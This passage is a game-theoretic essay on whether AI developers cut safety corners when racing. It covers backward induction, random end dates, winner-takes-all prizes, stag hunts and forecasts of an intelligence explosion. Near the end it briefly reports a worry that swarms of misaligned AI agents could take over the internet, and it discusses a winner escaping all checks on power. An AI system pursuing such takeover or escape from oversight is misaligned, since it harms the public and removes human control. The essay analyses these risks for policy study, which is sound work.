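If A and B know which round is the last, neither can be punished later for cutting corners in it, so both will. Because they will cut corners in the last round whatever happens, the threat of retaliation can't deter them in the round before, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. If both firms follow it in a contest of exactly ten years, each earns 10 points instead of the 30 that constant care would have earned. The same reasoning applies to a contest of a hundred rounds.

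People in experiments often take care anyway, and Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that this can be rational. If each player sees a small chance that the other follows tit for tat whatever its payoffs, that doubt can sustain care until the end is near, much as doubt sustained the chain store's threats.

Suppose each firm sees a 10 percent chance that the other is bound to grim trigger, and neither discounts the future. A firm that cuts corners with T rounds left shows that it isn't bound, so both cut corners from then on, and it earns at most 5 + (T − 1). If it stays careful until the other cuts corners or the last round arrives, it earns 3T + 2 against a bound rival and at least T − 1 against any other. Care is therefore better if

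0.1(3T + 2) + 0.9(T − 1) > T + 4,

which holds when at least 24 rounds are left. In a contest of a hundred rounds, both firms would stay careful for at least the first 77, even if neither was really bound to anything.

Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) that the unraveling depends on the stage game having only one equilibrium. If it has a good one and a bad one, the players can use the good one as a reward in the closing rounds. Suppose A and B also decide each year whether to share a repair network, which saves each of them 2.5 if both agree and nothing otherwise. Sharing and refusing are both equilibria, because agreeing alone achieves nothing. The firms can then plan to share in the last year only if both have been careful until then. A firm that cuts corners in year nine gains 2 and loses 2.5 a year later, so at any δ of 0.8 or more both firms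 take care in every year except the last. The plan is vulnerable because both firms would still prefer to share after a breach, so they may be tempted to forgive it.

Backward induction also requires common knowledge of the end date, meaning that each firm knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from this assumption can make cooperation possible again.

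Experimental results fall between backward induction and these replies. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted play well. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) reviewed earlier experiments and ran a new one in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They found that the payoffs and the number of rounds affected how often people cooperated at first, which would not happen if people reasoned backward from the end.

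The running example suggests why. A firm does better by starting careful and stopping once its rival cuts corners than by never taking care, provided it thinks the rival has at least a 1/(2T − 3) chance of following the same strategy, where T is the number of rounds. That threshold is 20 percent in a game of four rounds and about 8 percent in a game of eight.

With practice, though, the players in these experiments did move toward backward induction. They came to stay careful up to some round and then stop, and that round came earlier as they played more games. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, also asked players what they expected of each other and found that they expected play to go differently when the game had a fixed length.

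Simulations show a similar decline. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argued that care had flourished in Axelrod's evolutionary simulation partly because the set of competing rules was too narrow. In Nachbar's own simulations, which had a known last round, care could survive in part for a long time but eventually died out. Companies rarely repeat the same fixed-length contest, so they have less opportunity than laboratory players to learn when to stop taking care.

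### An ending that could come at any time

A random ending is much less harmful. If patience is 0.9 and the contest has a chance h of ending after each round, the discount factor δ is 0.9(1 − h). Restraint needs a δ of at least 1/2, so it survives as long as

h ≤ 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44.

At an h of 0.4, the contest lasts only two and a half rounds on average, but the firms can still keep each other careful because after every round there may be another in which to retaliate. In a contest that everyone knows will last exactly ten rounds, they can't, unless one of the replies to backward induction applies. Less patient firms need a lower h to sustain restraint. With a patience of 0.6, restraint fails once h exceeds about 0.17.

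The result depends on h staying roughly constant. If h is above about 0.72, the firms are too impatient even to take turns cutting corners. If everyone knew that h would rise above that level in year ten and stay there, no threat would work from then on, and year nine would in effect become the last round. Restraint can therefore break down years before the end if the end grows steadily more likely.

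### One unusually tempting round

Cartel members are most tempted to cheat when demand is unusually high. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986) that cartels would therefore compete harder in booms, and noted that cement prices seemed to move against the business cycle.

In the running example at a δ of 0.9, a breach costs A 2 in every later round, which is worth

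2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18

today. A therefore stays careful until the extra gain from cutting corners exceeds 18, which means a payoff of more than 21 for a lone corner-cutter, instead of the usual 5.

A temptation above this limit need not end the pact. Suppose that in one round out of five, chosen at random, a lone corner-cutter could earn 25. A pact that demanded care in those rounds would break, but the firms could agree in advance that both may cut corners in them. Each would then average 2.6 a round, and a breach in an ordinary round would still gain a firm 2 but lose it 14.4. A known last round would give the firms a reason to stop taking care beforehand, but these rounds would not, because the ordinary rounds resume afterwards.

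Such an exemption suits a price cartel better than a safety pact. When a cartel relaxes in a boom, its customers get lower prices. If developers relaxed their testing whenever a valuable new market opened, many people would start using the product just when it was least tested.

### A prize at the end

A final prize can weaken restraint because retaliation cannot undo an advantage gained in the race for it. Suppose two firms compete for a prize, and the contest has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. If both have behaved alike, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A round in which only one firm cuts corners raises its chance by 5 percentage points and lowers its rival's by the same amount. If both cut corners, their chances don't change.

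With a patience of 0.9, δ is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If A cuts corners once, it gains 2 now and 5 percent of the prize, whose present value is V. B then cuts corners for ever, so A loses 2 in every later round, which costs it

2 × 0.81/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 8.5.

B's retaliation stops A from extending its lead, but A keeps the 5 points it has. Restraint therefore holds only if

2 + 0.05V ≤ 8.5, which gives V ≤ 130.

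The prize arrives only when the contest ends, so its present value is lower than the amount the winner receives. With these numbers, the present value is 0.1/(1 − 0.81), or about 53 percent, of that amount, so a V of 130 corresponds to a prize of about 250.

| Chance of ending each round | Average number of rounds | Largest prize restraint can withstand, at present value | The same prize when the winner receives it |
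|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 259 | 1,528 |
| 5% | 20 | 196 | 568 |
| 10% | 10 | 131 | 248 |
| 20% | 5 | 63 | 88 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 28 | 35 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 7 | 8 |

Restraint holds in every row of the table when there is no prize. If there is one, a nearer finish weakens restraint because it leaves less time to punish a breach and raises the prize's present value.

In a contest that lasts ten rounds on average, a prize of 130 is still more than eight times what a careful firm expects to earn from the contest itself, and few ordinary markets offer anything like that. But if B needs two rounds instead of one to discover that A is cutting corners, the largest prize that restraint can withstand falls from about 250 to 69, because A builds up a lead of almost 10 points before any retaliation.

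### Models of a race for AI

Several models of AI development put the prize at the center and leave little or no room for retaliation. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, have each team choose a safety level once, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins. If ability also varies between 0 and 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

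| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's ability | Every team knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity both raise the danger here, as repeated games predict for large groups and strong temptations. More surprisingly, so does information about the teams' strength, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risk to stay ahead. The teams are safest when none of them knows who is strong.

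This last conclusion depends on teams choosing only once, which lets them use information to judge how much risk they need to take but not to punish anyone. In a repeated game, they can also use information about rivals' conduct to retaliate. The model gives a reason for caution about revealing how far ahead a developer is, but not for hiding whether it completed its tests.

In Gan's model, too, each lab sets its speed once. For three racing labs, a common rule would stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4. If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, over 90 percent of this difference in risk disappears, or 69 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. These shares would be smaller if Gan first made each lab count the harm it does to the others. The prize would also tempt labs in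 a repeated game, but the conclusion that one lab's restraint achieves little depends on each lab choosing only once, because its rivals then cannot respond to what it did.

#### Many rounds, but one finish

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which the first firm to finish wins the prize. Its speeds for safe and unsafe firms, and its kind of setback, match those in a similar race that Fernández Domingos and Han later gave to paid players. Each simulated firm follows one of three rules (always safe, always unsafe, or tit for tat), and firms tend to copy whichever rule earns most.

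When the finish is near, the prize outweighs everything earned on the way. Averaged over the rounds of the race, two safe firms get half a prize each and a safe firm gets nothing against an unsafe one. With a setback risk of p, an unsafe firm gets 1.5(1 − p) prizes against a safe firm and 0.75(1 − p) against another unsafe one. If half of all firms are of each kind, safety earns more only if

0.5 > (1.5 + 0.75)(1 − p), which gives p > 78 percent.

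Firms would all be better off acting safely at any setback risk above 33 percent. But until the risk is high enough for safety to prevail, they copy each other into a race that benefits none of them. With five firms in each race instead of two, safety prevails only if the risk exceeds 94 percent.

Adding tit for tat changes nothing, because a firm that follows it is careful in the first round, falls behind an unsafe rival and never catches up. It loses the prize just as an always-safe firm does. An earlier version of the work, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), called reciprocity irrelevant when supremacy is near and an efficient solution when it is distant.

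The irrelevance follows from a rule that gives the whole prize to whoever is ahead, however small the lead. In the calculation with A and B, one careful round lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and reciprocity can still sustain restraint when the prize is quite large. Which version is more realistic depends on whether a small lead decides the outcome or only improves the odds.

The finding about distant races also needs a correction. When the prize is too far away to matter and nobody monitors the firms, the published formulas imply that tit for tat does better than constant corner-cutting once the setback risk passes 25 percent, while unconditional safety does so only above 64 percent. But the formulas apply the setback risk only to firms that are always unsafe. A tit-for-tat firm facing such a rival is unsafe in every round except the first, yet in the formulas it runs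 no risk. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise from 25 to 50 percent. Reciprocity would still help, but over a much narrower range of risks.

Han and colleagues also found that distant races can produce too much caution. When the risk of a setback is low, firms may stay safe even though all of them would earn more by taking risks. But the study's measure of welfare includes only the racing firms' gains and losses, so it cannot show that the public would be better off if firms took more risks.

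#### Racing at a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find a critical market size above which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources makes the outcome safer below the critical size, because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed, but more dangerous above it.

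Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, revised in May 2026, takes this logic further. Two states can each deploy AGI, and the contest ends when one of them does. Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, and the chance of success is 50 percent. Failure is a catastrophe that costs each state 200, whoever caused it. The state that deploys expects

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60,

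and the other expects −100, so each would rather be the one to deploy. If a catastrophe costs 400, both expect to lose another 100, and deploying first is still better by 40. In Tan's formula for when a state will deploy, the cost of the catastrophe cancels out.

Tan therefore predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, will not slow a winner-takes-all race by itself. It could even speed the race up, because a state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has more reason to go first when the catastrophe looks worse. According to Tan, an accident helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could require a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, or guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, the deposit would have to be 400, four times the prize, or the loser's share about 48 percent.

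The cancellation depends on assuming that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If neither deploys, neither loses anything, and a state that expects its rival to wait has no reason to accept −60.

| Expected result for a state | Catastrophe costs each state 200 | Catastrophe costs each state 400 |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −60 | −160 |
| Its rival deploys | −100 | −200 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

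Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. In the first case, waiting is worth −100(1 − p), which beats −60 if p is above 40 percent. In the second case, p only has to be above 20 percent. A worse catastrophe makes restraint easier, because a state needs less confidence that its rival will hold back. An accident could also lower developers' estimate of the chance of success. If that estimate fell from 50 to 25 percent, the advantage of deploying first would fall from 40 to 15.

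Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that the study describes the time before a race begins, while in his model the race is under way and each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. Whether a warning accident would slow the race therefore depends on whether it can change that expectation.

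Even good monitoring might not preserve restraint. Tan expects it to calm the early stages, because a leader that can see its rival is years behind has time for safety work. Near the end, a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own, because the same monitoring that let both sides wait would now show them that they were in the last round.

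## Is advanced AI development such a one-time contest?

Retaliation and reputation lose their hold on a developer that expects one victory to settle everything. The argument that AI development is a contest of this kind has four premises:

- Some level of AI capability will give whoever reaches it first a decisive lead, one so large that rivals can no longer catch up or retaliate.
- Developers expect to reach that level soon.
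- Cutting corners now can change who gets there first.
- The winner will no longer need to fear rivals, customers or governments.

If all four hold, a firm that cuts corners today may never face the rounds in which others would punish it. Its rivals can work this out too, so they have little reason to avoid cutting corners themselves.

The idea of a decisive lead owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a position strong enough to dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give its owner "a decisive military advantage". Amodei accepts parts of the argument. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in November that authoritarian states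 must not build AI first. Aschenbrenner and Amodei are mainly concerned with countries. The argument is weaker for a company, because its own government could step in.

### Would a small lead become decisive?

So far no developer has kept the lead for long. The research organization Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index of AI model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

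In some of those changes, a developer overtook its own model. Globaia, which uses Epoch's data over a longer period, counts only 12 changes from one developer to another, so about five or more of the 17 must have been of this kind. Other changes may be noise. In one of Epoch's 2026 tables, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but each score's uncertainty range is more than ten points wide.

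Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI warns that tuning models to do well on particular tests can make some look more capable than they are.

In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, DeLong concludes that AI is no longer a winner-takes-all market if the top model's edge has really shrunk from 26 percent to 6. Percentages of Epoch's index mean little because the scale has no natural zero, but the frequent changes of leader support the same conclusion. Fudenberg and Koh review theoretical models of patent races. In some, a firm that falls behind gives up, while in others it can leapfrog the leader. AI developers have often leapfrogged one another so far. But the index covers mainly released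 models, so a developer with a much stronger internal model might not rank first until it released that model.

Past leads may also be a poor guide if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They define an intelligence explosion as AI progress so fast that years of advances take months or less. Better AI systems would do more of the research, and that research would produce still better systems.

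Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure this with a number, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows over time if it is below 1. Estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

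Suppose a leader and a follower both progress at ten times today's pace, with the follower four months behind. The gap would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace, but the follower would still reach every level four months after the leader. The lead would therefore be decisive only if the leader could use those months to stop the follower for good. Chan and colleagues think a state might do this by turning a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace.

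They also give reasons for doubt. AI may surpass people in hacking or mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give others time to respond. Scientific experiments and supply chains take time however clever the planner is, and technology spreads. Nuclear weapons, the only precedent Aschenbrenner suggests for such an advantage, are a mixed example, because the United States was the only country to have them from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still built its own.

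By developers' own measures, AI research is being automated quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. They judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would cause an explosion, but are probably getting close. A shortage of computing power could still prevent one. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Training runs, which can take three months or more, might also slow the feedback loop.

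### How soon do developers expect it?

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because they describe different milestones. In its statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic expected AI comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. The AI Futures Project titled its November 2026 update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, according to the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The median expert in a spring 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey put AGI at 2050, under a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century. None of these dates is a forecast of a decisive lead, which might come later or never.

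This disagreement weakens backward induction, which needs a known last round. An uncertain end date works more like a chance each year that the contest will end. If a developer has a patience of 0.9 a year and thinks this chance is the same every year, its median estimate of the end date determines its discount factor, δ.

| Median date for the end, seen from the end of 2026 | Chance of ending each year | δ if rivals respond once a year | δ if rivals respond every quarter |
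|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| End of 2030 | 16% | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| End of 2050 | 3% | 0.87 | 0.97 |

In the running example, developers can sustain mutual care only if δ is at least 0.5. The only developer in the table below that level is one that expects the contest to end within about a year, and even it would stay careful if its rivals could see its conduct and respond within a quarter. But the table leaves out the prize for winning, and a large prize can lead developers to cut corners at any of these values. It also assumes that the chance of the contest ending does not rise over time.

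Disagreement between the developers about when the contest will end is more dangerous. If A expects it to last until 2050, B expects it to end in 2027, and they respond to each other only once a year, A's patience does not help. B will cut corners, and A has to plan for that.

### Would cutting corners decide who wins?

Fudenberg and Koh name Marc Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and Tyler Cowen among those who have argued that if one firm slows down, a rival will press ahead. In a ChinaTalk interview, Amodei called the same argument about the United States and China "absolutely correct". He suggested building a lead through export controls and then using part of it, perhaps six months out of two years, for safety.

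Small savings of time matter more in a close race. Suppose two developers are equally strong, but luck makes the difference between their arrival dates vary with a standard deviation of four months. A developer that saves six weeks by skipping tests raises its chance of arriving first from 50 to about 64 percent. If the standard deviation were a year, its chance would rise only to about 55 percent. The frequent changes of leader are evidence against a lasting lead, but they also suggest that corner-cutting could decide who arrives first.

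The race between the United States and China looks less close in computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage at about ten to one, so modest safety rules seem unlikely to decide the outcome. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that an Anthropic policy paper cites an even wider gap between chip makers, with an estimate that Huawei will reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

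Chinese developers nevertheless remain close to the frontier. Anthropic attributes this partly to smuggled chips and to American computing power accessed through data centers abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants measures against unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If followers rely on the leader's work in this way, a slower leader would slow them down too, and a leader that cut corners would gain less ground than it expected. mtslive's *America First* calls it very plausible that pacing American models would slow open models elsewhere, though it bases this on one researcher's rough estimate.

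The temptation to cut corners is probably strongest between the leading American companies, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a tenfold advantage over the other. Alberto thinks these two will be hard for anyone else to catch. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, the company either does not think a few months will settle the contest or values something else more than winning it. But this is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot see how much it gave up.

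### Could the winner ignore everyone else?

Until a developer has won, it needs other people's money. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI had raised $20 billion from investors and that Anthropic had filed a draft prospectus for a share sale. Developers also need chips, electricity and permission to operate. A company with the best model in the world would still need all of these the day after its breakthrough, so suppliers and governments could still punish it for some time.

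Chan and colleagues point out that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. An intelligence explosion could give someone that ability, and automating state functions could later reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. But to escape punishment altogether, a company would have to outdo both its rivals and its own government. A state, or a company working with one, is a more plausible winner.

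Rivals may also meet in more than one business. Suppose A and B share a second business that earns each of them 3 a round, and B would end it if A cut corners on safety. At a δ of 0.855, A would then lose about 29.5 in later rounds after a breach instead of about 11.8, so it would resist a much larger temptation. This helps only if A still needs the second business after the breach, which a firm that expected to win everything would not.

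### Catastrophe and victory

A contest can also end in a catastrophe, which rules out later rounds for everybody, including the developer that caused it, while a victory rules them out only for the losers. The two endings affect restraint in opposite ways.

Suppose that when A alone cuts corners, there is some chance that the contest ends in that round. If it continues, both firms cut corners in every later round, and it can no longer end early. At a δ of 0.855, constant care is worth 20.7 to A, and a breach that can't end the contest is worth 10.9. A 10 percent chance of ending the contest in catastrophe lowers the value of the breach to 10.3. If the contest could instead end in a victory that gives A 5 in every later round, a 42 percent chance of victory would make the breach worthwhile. If victory gave A 20 a round, a 9 percent chance would be enough.

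The race may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma if winning recklessly could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each of two developers values winning at 100, losing at −100 and a catastrophe at −900. Whoever builds the most powerful AI first causes a catastrophe with some fixed probability. If both try, each has an even chance of being first.

| What happens | A's expected result at a 5% risk of catastrophe | At a 20% risk |
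|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 50 | −100 |
| Both build | −45 | −180 |
| Only B builds | −140 | −260 |

At a 5 percent risk, A does better by building whether or not B builds, as in the running example. At 20 percent, A prefers to wait if B waits, and builds only if it expects B to build. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Both sides waiting and both sides building are each stable outcomes, and the difficulty is trusting the other side to wait. An agreement to wait would then need good evidence that the other side was waiting, but it would not need penalties.

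The change comes at a risk of 10 percent, which is 100/(100 + 900). It would come at 1 percent if a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and at 50 percent if the two were equally large. Fudenberg and Koh's model also has two stable outcomes at intermediate hazards, racing and pacing, and firms may settle into either.

Trust can still be hard to reach. At a 20 percent risk, A should wait only if it thinks B is at least 44 percent likely to wait. If A thinks losing would be as bad as a catastrophe, the change still comes at a 10 percent risk, but at a 20 percent risk A should wait only if it thinks B is at least 80 percent likely to do the same. Portraying a rival's victory as a disaster can therefore undermine an agreement that both sides would prefer.

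The example also leaves out the benefits that waiting would delay. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and someone who believes this will count a long delay as a loss rather than as 0. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because careful work can lower the chance. A developer that thinks it can reduce the risk enough by being careful has less reason to wait, but it still has a reason to want its rival to be careful.

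### What if rivals only believe in a final sprint?

A false belief that the contest is nearly over can do much of the same damage as a real last round. In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety. In the example with a 20 percent risk, A should build if it thinks there is more than a 56 percent chance that B will build whatever A does. A might be sure that no decisive lead exists and still have to race because B thinks otherwise. If B then sees A speeding up, B will probably take it as confirmation of its own belief.

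Public statements give each side grounds for such expectations. Alberto reports that Trump rejected the proposed slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the narrative that whoever reaches something like AGI wins, counting it among the ideas that have locked the United States and China into a struggle for dominance. Developers have contributed to these expectations too. Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 to argue that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and The Decoder described the paper as presenting a make-or-break question.

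Warnings about safety can have the same side effect. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet. A rival that believes this has more reason to fear a reckless victory, so it needs less trust in others before it will hold back. But it also learns that one of the best-informed people in the industry thinks little time is left, so it has reason to expect others to rush.
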